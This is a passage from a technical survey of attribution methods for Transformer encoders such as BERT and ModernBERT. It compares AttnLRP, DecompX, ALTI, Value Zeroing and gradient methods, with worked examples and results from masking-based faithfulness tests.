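Freezing the attention weights makes the scores conserve the class score by ignoring how tokens affect the output through those weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead propagates relevance through the softmax. It keeps Ali and colleagues' treatment of normalization but uses two different rules for attention.

The first rule splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. Half of each contribution α_ij v_j goes to the attention weight and half to the value vector. The same rule later divides an attention score's relevance between the query and the key. For the softmax itself, the rule is InputXGradient:

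```
R(e_j) = e_j × (R(α_j) − α_j Σ_k R(α_k))
```

Here e_j is the attention score for position j before the softmax.

In the small encoder, the three contributions to the class score are 0, 0.3 and −0.4. Half of each (0, 0.15 and −0.2) stays with the values, and the other half, which totals −0.05, goes to the attention weights. Token a's attention score is ln 3, so it receives ln 3 × (0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.198. The attention scores for C and b are 0 and receive nothing. The last split gives 0.099 each to C's first coordinate, which supplies the query, and a's flag.

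| | C | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient | +0.396 | +0.696 | −0.400 | +0.691 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| AttnLRP | +0.099 | +0.249 | −0.2 | +0.148 |
| Fall in class score when zeros replace the token | +0.4 | +0.567 | −0.4 | |

AttnLRP does give *a* some credit for its flag, but its total has the wrong sign. Achtibat and colleagues accept that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance. A softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are 0, and they regard this default as a hidden bias that should absorb some of the relevance. They report that most earlier rules forced the softmax to conserve relevance and could become numerically unstable.

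The main test in the AttnLRP paper removes tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measures the area between the two curves. On film reviews with Llama 2, AttnLRP scored 2.50, frozen attention 1.72 and plain InputXGradient 0.12. On next-word prediction, the scores were 10.93, 7.85 and 0.18.

AttnLRP's advantage over frozen attention depends on the model. In question answering on Mixtral, AttnLRP's top token fell inside the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for frozen attention. On Flan-T5, the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap on Mixtral to its additional softmax, which routes tokens to specialized sub-networks, and to its gated feed-forward layers. On an image classifier, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and frozen attention 6.06 when both used the same noise-reducing rule for linear layers.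 Without that rule, frozen attention scored 2.53, so the treatment of linear layers mattered far more there than that of attention.

### A test with known evidence

None of those models was an encoder like BERT, but Arras and colleagues included two such encoders in a comparison based on subject-verb agreement. They took about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number stand between the subject and the verb, and used a parser to identify the subject. They used each method to explain the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. A good explanation should highlight the subject.

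The comparison also included ALTI-Logit, whose token scores leave out the feed-forward networks' contributions. Arras and colleagues did not run it on BERT because BERT normalizes after each block, which would have required a substantial redesign of the method.

The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. "LRP" refers to LRP with frozen attention weights, and the gradient row gives the result for whichever norm did better.

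| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | | | .867 | .885 | .690 | .614 |
| LRP | .688 | .560 | .738 | .823 | .690 | .747 |
| AttnLRP | .775 | .641 | .705 | .779 | .884 | .885 |
| Gradient norm | .775 | .555 | .592 | .579 | .283 | .275 |
| InputXGradient | .292 | .212 | .262 | .321 | .365 | .377 |
| Random | .080 | .080 | .277 | .277 | .241 | .241 |

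Freezing the non-linear steps more than doubled InputXGradient's score on both BERT models. Sending relevance through the softmax improved results further on BERT and Llama but worsened them on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand why. This step gives tokens credit for attracting attention, which could plausibly help in this task because the model has to pick out the subject from among misleading nouns, but that should apply to GPT-2 as well.

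On BERT-base, the plain gradient norm did as well as AttnLRP. This fits the shortcut experiments, in which norms were good at finding important tokens. The agreement task also tests only whether a method locates the evidence. When Arras and colleagues tried to score signs, expecting positive relevance on the subject and zero or negative relevance elsewhere, most methods did worse than random. They concluded that the expectation was wrong.

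The results also depend heavily on correct labels. An earlier benchmark labeled the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small (1 if the labeled subject always ranks first) was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones.

### Why LRP departs from blank-out scores

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared both treatments of attention with blank-out scores. They first show that AttnLRP's equal split depends on how a program groups a multiplication. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so y is 24:

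| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal split among three factors at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| InputXGradient | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Blank-out score, replacing the input with 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The function is the same in every row. You et al. found the same problem in two small digit classifiers that use attention without softmax. The classifiers had identical weights and differed only in the order of multiplication, but AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at 0.79 instead of 1. BERT's softmax prevents this particular regrouping, so the result applies to BERT only indirectly.

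In this example, no method can both conserve the output and match the blank-out scores, because the output is 24 and the scores add up to 72. Freezing also still needs a convention for which factor to treat as the constant.

The second experiment used BERT classifiers and correlated each method's scores with blank-out scores:

| Method | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 0.52 | 0.26 |
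| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Freezing attention was much better on SST and barely different on IMDb. When You and colleagues switched individual layers of AttnLRP to frozen attention, the largest gains came in the middle and later layers. They blame the softmax rule, which uses the slope at the observed attention scores. When several scores are large but similar, the slope is a poor guide to what would happen if one were removed.

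Part of the result may come from how they removed tokens. They hid each token from attention, which raises the other tokens' weights in proportion. In the small encoder, this lowers the class score by 0.025 for C and 0.9 for a, and raises it by 0.475 for b. These effects correlate better with the frozen-attention scores (0.97) than with AttnLRP's (0.94). If token vectors are replaced with zeros instead, AttnLRP correlates better (0.99) than frozen attention (0.96). An example with three tokens is too small to support conclusions about BERT, but it shows that the way tokens are removed can decide which attribution method looks more faithful.

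A deletion test also gave mixed results. AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than frozen attention on SST (0.83 against 0.79) but slightly worse on IMDb (6.36 against 6.75).

### Gated feed-forward layers in newer encoders

ModernBERT, an encoder released in 2024 as a replacement for BERT, has a different kind of feed-forward network. It computes two linear functions of its input, applies an activation to one, and multiplies the results:

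```
g = y W_G      u = y W_U
f = (act(g) × u) W_D
```

Freezing the activation ratio is no longer enough, because g × u is still a product of two functions of the input. For example, if the activation is ReLU, one token supplies g = 2 and another supplies u = 3, the neuron outputs 6.

| Backward rule | Token supplying g | Token supplying u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both branches at full strength | 6 | 6 | 12 |
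| Gate frozen | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Each branch halved | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Removing either token would lower the output by 6. Freezing the gate gives no credit to the token that let the other's content through, just as frozen attention gives none to token a's flag. LibraGrad and AttnLRP halve the gradient through each branch.

DecompX can adopt the halved rule too. With r = act(g)/g, token t's part of the product is

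```
½ r g_t u + ½ r g u_t
```

where g_t and u_t are its parts of the two branches. This is linear in the token's parts, so the forward and backward directions agree again. The evidence for halving is the drop from 71.7 to 67.0 on EVA2-S without it. That ablation compares halving with no correction, not with freezing the gate, which would also conserve the output.

ModernBERT's other changes need less work. It normalizes before each block instead of after it, which changes the order of the matrices but not the argument. It also has almost no bias terms, so the token scores sum to something closer to the full class score. Position enters through the queries and keys, so it gets no credit when the attention weights are frozen. For code that must handle many architectures, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches LRP rules to the elementary operations that PyTorch-style libraries record,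 so a new type of layer needs no rule of its own.

### Recent versions for decoder models

DePass, one of two recent methods that apply these ideas to decoders, pushes token parts forward. It uses a softmax to split each neuron's output among the tokens, so a token's share is not a fixed multiple of its part. The associativity argument therefore fails, and no single backward pass through frozen steps can reproduce DePass's scores.

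*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output vector for the predicted word, carries it back through the layers, and takes its dot product with each token's input vector. This is the backward order from the derivation, with weights that set how much credit each route gets. The weights for the two branches of a gated layer add up to 1, as do those for the query, key and value routes in attention. Like AttnLRP, the method uses the softmax's slope, so it does not conserve the class score exactly.

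They tested it on Llama 3.1 by replacing the highest-scored tokens' vectors with zeros, then by keeping only those tokens. The combined scores, where higher is better, were:

| Method | Factual prompts | Question answering | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Last layer's attention weights | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
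| Attention weights averaged over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| InputXGradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

The comparison leaves out LRP and AttnLRP, the methods most similar to the one tested, so that method's gain over InputXGradient could come mainly from fixes to the backward pass that all three share. Neither paper tested encoders, where the ranking of methods might differ, as it did between BERT and GPT-2 in the agreement task.

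## Testing attributions by masking tokens

Most of the evidence for preferring one attribution method to another comes from masking tokens, running the model again and measuring how much the prediction changes. The result depends on the model, what replaces the masked tokens and whether the scores are signed, as well as on the attribution itself.

### The measures, worked on the small encoder

A masking test needs an order in which to hide the tokens. Write p(x) for the predicted class's probability on the full text, and p(x, n) for its probability once the first n tokens in the order are hidden. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall over all N tokens:

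```
AOPC(order) = (1/N) Σ_n [p(x) − p(x, n)]        n = 1, …, N
```

Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the highest-scored tokens are removed first, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first, and lower is better because the remaining tokens should be enough to keep the prediction. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions, but other papers vary them. Ferrando and colleagues delete only the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and for sufficiency they keep only those tokens. Modarressi and colleagues mask tokens instead of deleting them, average over masking rates and call the result AOPC. Scores from these last two papers are therefore not comparable.

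The remaining measure compares an attribution with blank-out scores:

```
blank-out score of t = p(x) − p(x with t replaced)
```

It is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, usually averaged over texts.

Suppose a sigmoid turns the small encoder's class score into the probability of "positive". The score is −0.1, so the encoder predicts "negative" with probability 0.525. The masking test replaces hidden words with zero vectors and leaves C in place because it is a special token. Hiding b lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.099, hiding a raises it by 0.136, and hiding both lowers it by 0.025. An attribution that ranks b above a therefore has a comprehensiveness of (0.099 + 0.025)/2 = 0.062, and one that ranks a above b has (−0.136 + 0.025)/2 = −0.055.

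The blank-out scores are 0.099 for b, −0.097 for C and −0.136 for a. The signed scores below are for "negative", so their signs are the reverse of those in earlier sections.

| Method | C | a | b | Comprehensiveness | Correlation with blank-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0 | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0.062 | 1 |
| InputXGradient, signed sum | −0.396 | −0.696 | +0.400 | 0.062 | 1 |
| InputXGradient, L2 norm | 0.396 | 0.496 | 0.400 | −0.055 | −0.5 |
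| ALTI | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.062 | 0.5 |
| Rollout | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.055 | −0.5 |

The two InputXGradient rows use the same gradient, but reducing it to a norm moves the method from the top of the table to the bottom.

### Comparisons from 2020 to 2023

The main comparisons used encoders no larger than BERT-base, and in each one a method introduced in the same paper ranked at or near the top.

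Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder with vectors of length 128 to predict whether a sentence's next verb is singular or plural. They computed blank-out scores by replacing each token with an "unknown" token, and averaged the correlations over 2,000 test sentences. For the final layer's [CLS] row:

| Method | With blank-out scores | With input gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 |
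| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds a single token, had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out scores. So rollout over six layers did only slightly better than first-layer attention alone.

On DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained for sentiment, the correlations with gradients fell to 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. That test used 100 examples and no blank-out scores, so rollout's 0.13 should be compared with its earlier 0.54 correlation with gradients, not its 0.71 correlation with blank-out scores. The 0.71 doesn't seem to hold for BERT either. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* correlated rollout with blank-out scores on another agreement task and got −0.10 for pre-trained BERT and −0.07 after fine-tuning. Besides using a different model, the second set-up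 reads the [MASK] row instead of the [CLS] row, but a result from a very small encoder is clearly weak evidence about a larger one.

Ferrando and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT on three sentiment datasets and on verb agreement. The comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better, were:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |
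| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| InputXGradient, mean absolute value | 0.207 | 0.087 | 0.213 | 0.285 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.204 | 0.083 | 0.192 | 0.284 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |

The sufficiency scores, where lower is better, were:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
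| ALTI | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.084 | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.171 |
| InputXGradient, mean absolute value | 0.073 | 0.098 | 0.054 | 0.145 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.076 | 0.101 | 0.052 | 0.145 |
| GlobEnc | 0.125 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.178 |
| Rollout | 0.270 | 0.102 | 0.185 | 0.292 |

ALTI also performed best on SST-2 with RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Averaged over all the models and datasets, it beat the L2 norm of Integrated Gradients by 58% on comprehensiveness and 38% on sufficiency. Its lead was largest on the longer reviews in Yelp and IMDb. All these methods gave unsigned scores, so none had the advantage of identifying which words opposed the prediction.

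A year later Modarressi and colleagues ran their masking test on BERT with two single-text tasks, SST-2 and HateXplain, and two tasks that pair one text with another, MNLI and QNLI. The AOPC values were:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
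| InputXGradient | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |

DecompX performs best on every task, but the order of the other methods varies. On MNLI and QNLI, which use pairs of texts, both gradient methods beat ALTI, although ALTI beat them in every earlier comparison. None of those comparisons used pairs, so ALTI's advantage over gradients may hold only for single texts.

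DecompX also did best when the least important tokens were masked first. On SST-2 the average fall was −0.001 for DecompX, 0.040 for ALTI, 0.062 for Integrated Gradients and 0.088 for InputXGradient. When only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest were kept, BERT's accuracy dropped 2.64 points from 92.89%. The drop was 7.34 points with the best of the other vector-based methods and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

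### Signed scores against unsigned baselines

DecompX's lead over the gradient methods could come from its decomposition or from its use of signed scores for the predicted class to rank tokens. Modarressi and colleagues reduced the gradient baselines to L2 norms, which have no sign, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

Signs matter in a masking test because an unsigned ranking can put strong opposing words first. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, BERT classified a film review in which the word "eastwood" had the highest score of any token by gradient norm, which is unsigned, and the lowest by two signed methods, InputXGradient and LIME. LIME hides random subsets of tokens and fits a linear model to the outputs. If "eastwood" did count against the prediction, a masking test based on gradient norm would hide an opposing word first, while tests based on the other two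 methods would hide it last.

The SST-2 accuracies also suggest that the sign of the scores matters. With the highest-scored tokens masked, BERT's accuracy averaged 40.8% under DecompX, and between 57.7% and 67.1% under ALTI, GlobEnc and the two gradient methods. SST-2 has two balanced classes, so removing all the evidence should leave accuracy at about 50%. To push it lower, a method has to remove the evidence for the prediction and leave the evidence against it, which an unsigned ranking can do only by chance. The −0.001 for the least important tokens is also consistent with this, because a signed ranking puts the opposing words at the bottom of the list.

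DecompX's ability to find the opposing words is a real strength. But InputXGradient and Integrated Gradients also have signed versions, which the experiment left out. ALTI and GlobEnc have none, so their losses to DecompX do reflect a limit of the methods. The Integrated Gradients baseline was also at a disadvantage because it used a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps, well below the usual 20 to 300.

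Separating sign from method would take four rankings on the same model and texts. As the equivalence with the backward pass showed, DecompX without biases is InputXGradient with certain steps frozen, so the comparison reduces to two choices, whether to freeze the steps and whether to keep the sign. The known AOPC values on SST-2 fill only part of the grid:

| Source of the token scores | Signed score | Absolute value of the same score |
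|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | unknown | unknown (0.310 with an L2 norm) |
| Frozen steps, as in DecompX without biases | 0.635 | unknown |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of sign, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the method. The right-hand column should use the absolute value of the token's summed score, because an L2 norm over coordinates is a different reduction and would add a third factor. The ordinary gradients must be taken after BERT's first normalization, since signed scores taken before it are only rounding error.

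No published study of BERT appears to have run all four. The nearest result is DecompX's own ablation without the classification head, which scores tokens by vector length, so its scores have no sign and aren't specific to a class. This version falls to 0.288 on SST-2, below both gradient baselines. Compared with Integrated Gradients, the stronger baseline, it is level on QNLI (0.380 against 0.381), slightly behind on HateXplain (0.435 against 0.445) and slightly ahead on MNLI (0.591 against 0.579). DecompX therefore has almost no lead when both methods are unsigned. Sign may not explain the whole difference, though, because this version also lacks the head. Running the grid's missing entry for frozen steps would separate the two effects.

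Edin and colleagues compared eight methods, including DecompX, LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and occlusion of one token at a time. All four give signed scores, and the last three also hide tokens with the same [MASK] replacement as the test, which should favour them. DecompX still did best on long Yelp reviews, and signed scores alone would not explain its lead over other signed methods there. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME and Integrated Gradients seemed to do better.

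### Value Zeroing and redundant words

*Value Zeroing* has a good record on one kind of test and a bad one on another. Its good result is for blank-out scores. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* replaced each token with an "unknown" token and measured the fall in the correct word's probability relative to the wrong one ("do" against "does", for example). It then combined each method's layer scores by rollout and correlated them with the blank-out scores:

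| Layer score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Norms of the attention output | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Even the best correlation is low, perhaps partly because a single cue decides the answer in this task. In one example, blanking out the cue "pictures" lowered the correct verb's probability by 0.99. The other tokens have little effect, but a rank correlation weights their order as heavily as the cue's position.

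Modarressi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing with cumulative masking on RoBERTa models for SST-2 and MNLI and found that it did poorly. *NormXLogit* (2024) reports similar trouble on SST-2 with BERT. Modarressi and colleagues mainly blame the earlier test, which blanked out one token at a time and so, they argue, missed what tokens do together. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either "great" or "amusing" may change nothing because the other word still makes the review positive. Both words then get blank-out scores near zero, even though the prediction depends on them.

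The extreme case is a model that outputs 1 if either of two words is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, masking one leaves the output unchanged, so each word scores 0, but masking both lowers the output by 1. Edin and colleagues use this function to show that no attribution can satisfy a test that requires scores to match the effect of removing every subset of tokens, because the two scores would each have to be 0 and also add up to 1.

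The argument is convincing for sentiment, and is a good reason not to rely on blank-out scores there. It is weaker as an objection to the original experiment, whose sentences come from a collection designed so that one word determines the answer. No other word provides the same information, so removing that word alone is a fair test. Both results can therefore be right if Value Zeroing is good at finding a single cue but bad at ranking many words that all contribute to the answer. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that the set-ups differ, since their models were classifiers while the earlier ones filled in a masked word.

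The redundancy argument also explains why one test might overrate Value Zeroing, but not why the method fails the other test. *NormXLogit* suggests two causes. One is that Value Zeroing itself removes value vectors one at a time, so a second word carrying the same information can hide the first one's effect. The other is rollout, which can't be the whole explanation because ALTI also uses it and does far better under cumulative masking. Still, rollout may suit Value Zeroing especially badly because Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection out of its scores, and norm-based scores that did the same gained little from multiplication across layers. Nobody seems to have checked this by adding a measured residual share before multiplying.

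### Texts the model has never seen

A review with half its words masked is unlike anything in a sentiment classifier's training data. If masking lowers the probability of the predicted class, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input.

[MASK] appears in BERT's pre-training but not normally in its fine-tuning, and this seems to matter. Bastings and colleagues ran LIME with different replacements on their planted shortcuts. With 3,000 altered texts per example, precision with the "unknown" token was at least as high as with [MASK] in eight of nine cases, and in one it was 0.88 against 0.62. They suggest that the model had learned to handle unknown tokens during fine-tuning. Deleting tokens did worse on average than either replacement.

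The problem is more visible in GPT-2, which has no mask token. Edin and colleagues had to use its end-of-text marker instead, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency were about the same, meaning that it hardly mattered whether the most or the least important words were replaced first. They suspect that an end-of-text marker in mid-sentence disrupts the model whatever it replaces.

Masking tests may also be circular, since methods that compute scores by hiding tokens do well on tests that hide tokens. Ferrando and colleagues cite a finding that such tests favour these methods because of noise from unnatural inputs. The comparison of LRP with blank-out scores also depended on how tokens were removed.

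One way to avoid this problem is to train a new model on the shortened texts, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. In another test, Modarressi and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring 20% of the words in each text (40% for pairs of texts) and trained a new BERT on them. On SST-2 the new model scored 92.2 with the words DecompX selected, 88.3 with ALTI's and 67.2 with InputXGradient's. On HateXplain, DecompX led ALTI by only 1.7 points. This test is also flawed, because the new model can succeed with words that the old one never used. It may also favour signed scores, since words chosen because they support the old model's prediction can reveal that prediction to the new model.

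Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid a replacement token altogether. They average over everything the token could have been:

```
score of t = log  p(response | prompt) / Σ_v p(v | rest of prompt) · p(response | prompt with v at t)
```

The sum runs over the vocabulary and weights each alternative v by its probability given the other tokens, so plausible alternatives dominate and the texts stay close to natural language. The paper applies this to models that generate text. The same idea could work for classifiers, because BERT's pre-training task directly provides the probabilities of replacement words, but it would take much more computation than inserting one [MASK]. The method still changes one position at a time, so it has the same problem with "great and amusing".

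### What counts as a high score

Even a perfect attribution can get a mediocre comprehensiveness. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four inputs, all equal to 1:

```
f1 = 0.2 x1 + 0.3 x2 + 0.1 x3 + 0.4 x4
f2 = 0.0 x1 + 0.1 x2 + 0.7 x3 + 0.2 x4
```

Both models output 1, and the correct attribution for each is its list of coefficients. Removing inputs one at a time, largest attribution first, lowers f1 by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. It lowers f2 by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.9. f2 gets the better score only because it relies on fewer inputs.

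Interactions between inputs also change the limits. In Edin and colleagues' examples, the best possible comprehensiveness was 0.6 for a model that needs either one of two inputs, since removing the first has no effect. It was 0.925 for a model that needs both, since removing the first already has the full effect.

Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of tokens could give for this model and text, and to place the attribution between them:

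```
normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
```

Trying every order is feasible for about a dozen tokens. For longer texts, beam search builds up orders one token at a time and keeps only the few most promising. With five candidates, this took about a minute on BERT for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token text. Models trained on one news dataset needed 1,000 candidates, possibly because several tokens have an effect only when removed together.

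The limits varied widely among real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) had already warned against using masking measures to compare how interpretable different models are. By the same reasoning, ALTI's scores of 0.317 on BERT and 0.269 on RoBERTa do not show that it explains BERT better.

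Comparisons of methods on one model are much safer than comparisons of models. For a single text, normalization subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same range, so it can change how much the text counts in the average but not the order of the methods on that text. For comprehensiveness, the rankings of methods with and without normalization agreed closely, with Kendall correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 over five datasets. For rankings of models, the correlations went as low as 0.25. The orderings of methods on BERT should therefore mostly hold.

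Normalized scores also show how much a method could still improve. On a scale from 0 for the worst token order to 1 for the best, DecompX scored 0.75 on long Yelp reviews for a BERT model trained on IMDb, but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Every method did worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues guess that this model violates some assumption the methods share, such as independence between tokens, but they have not confirmed it.

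### Controlling how much text remains

The tests described so far use only the order of the scores. "Soft" tests, developed for generative models, also use the size of the scores. They keep each token's input vector with a probability equal to its score, set it to zero otherwise, and measure how much the model's output distribution changes. Researchers designed them to avoid abruptly removing a fixed block of tokens.

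*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found a serious fault in this. If one method's scores are all half the size of another's, it keeps half as many words, though the two agree completely on what matters. On IMDb reviews with Llama 3.1, the original soft sufficiency score, where higher is better, went largely with the number of words kept:

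| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| InputXGradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every established method in the comparison. To correct for this, the paper raises all of a method's scores to a power α, which preserves their order and is chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. If the target is 0.6, α = 1/2 changes them to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The paper repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and averages over the resulting curve.

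When every method kept the same amount of text, random scores came last on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, averaged over five datasets, but no method clearly led. On Llama, DeepLIFT (a relative of Integrated Gradients), InputXGradient and Integrated Gradients scored 0.505, 0.504 and 0.504, against 0.427 for random scores. Grad-ELLM came first on comprehensiveness for both models, though on Mistral it scored only 0.520, against 0.499 for random scores. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text remained, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to show users just a few highlighted words.

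The BERT comparisons mask a fixed share of tokens, which already keeps the amount equal, so this fault does not affect them. They are affected by another choice in the paper, which runs the test either with attention recomputed on the altered text or with attention held at its original weights. Holding attention fixed suits methods such as DecompX that freeze it. In the small encoder, token a has an effect of 0.3 when attention is fixed, which equals its DecompX score, and 0.567 when attention is recomputed. Tests on BERT normally recompute attention, so they measure an effect that the formulas of these methods are not designed to estimate.

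### Evidence known in advance

Another way to avoid masking is to set up the test so that the important tokens are already known. Bastings and colleagues do this by training the model to rely on planted shortcuts, so the attribution method can work on the text unchanged.

LIME, the signed perturbation method, did fairly well on BERT. With the "unknown" token and 3,000 altered texts, it found single planted tokens with a precision of 0.98 to 1.00, but its precision fell to between 0.59 and 0.88 when the shortcut needed two tokens. The L2 norm of the plain gradient kept a precision of 0.87 or above throughout and needs one backward pass. The L2 norm is therefore the best choice here, although it handicaps gradients in a masking test. It works here because the planted tokens are overwhelmingly important and always support the predicted label, so there is no strong opposing word to mistake for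 them.

The choice of reduction has also misled people on this test. Bastings and colleagues cite a study that used signed means and found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time, a failure they attribute to the averaging. They did not test ALTI or DecompX. Running both on the planted shortcuts would help check the masking results, although a method that finds an artificial token may still rank ordinary words badly.

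*B-cos LM* (2025) includes DecompX in a test with known evidence that requires no special training. The test builds on an older idea: it joins pieces of different documents into one text and checks whether the scores for a class fall on the piece that belongs to it. DecompX scored 84.5, 63.3 and 66.8 on the paper's three datasets, where higher is better. Each piece is ordinary text, so the results don't depend on a replacement token, but they show little about how well a method ranks the words within the right piece. The agreement sentences of Arras and colleagues have annotated subjects, which locate the evidence more precisely, but neither test checks whether the scores have the right sign.

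### Agreement across random seeds

Ferrando and colleagues also asked whether explanations stay the same when only the random starting point of training changes. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 from ten starting points and compared every pair of the resulting models in two ways. The first was the rank correlation between the two models' scores for the same text. The second was the Jaccard similarity of their top 25% of tokens, which is the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either. In a 20-token text, each selection has five tokens, so if three are shared, the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

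ALTI's explanations agreed more across the ten models than those of the gradient methods, on both measures. The test is based on implementation invariance, the requirement in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that models with the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanations. But ten models that agree on most test reviews can still differ on other inputs, and they may reach the same answer from different words, in which case a faithful method should give different explanations.

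A method can also have high agreement across models without being faithful to them. Scoring words by their rarity, for example, would give identical scores for all ten models because it ignores the models entirely. ALTI does use the model, but it leaves out the feed-forward output and the classification head, so differences between seeds in those parts barely affect its scores. Its stability therefore adds little evidence of faithfulness, though it is useful to someone who wants a heatmap that stays similar after retraining, and it rules out the possibility that the masking results came from one unusually favorable model.

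## Diagnosing why two methods disagree

Masking tests can show which of two rankings better predicts the effect of missing tokens, but not why the rankings differ. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some explanations are better than others. For Transformer encoders, much of the disagreement depends on which model components each method takes into account.

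In the table, "used" means that a component affects the scores much as it affects the model's output. "Frozen" means that the method keeps the component's behavior fixed as it was on the text being explained. "Assumed" means that the method replaces the component with a fixed guess, and "ignored" means that the method leaves it out.

| Method | Attention weights | Values | First residual | Normalizations | Feed-forward network | Classification head | Sign | Attention pattern may change |
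|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | frozen | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | no | no |
| Rollout | frozen | ignored | assumed | ignored | ignored | ignored | no | no |
| GlobEnc | frozen | used | used | frozen | ignored | ignored | no | no |
| ALTI | frozen | used | used | first frozen, second ignored | ignored | ignored | no | no |
| Value Zeroing | frozen | used | used | used | used | ignored | no | no |
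| DecompX | frozen | used | used | frozen | frozen | frozen | yes | no |
| AttnLRP | used | used | used | frozen | frozen | frozen | yes | slightly |
| InputXGradient | used | used | used | used | used | used | if summed | slightly |
| Blank-out score | used | used | used | used | used | used | yes | fully |

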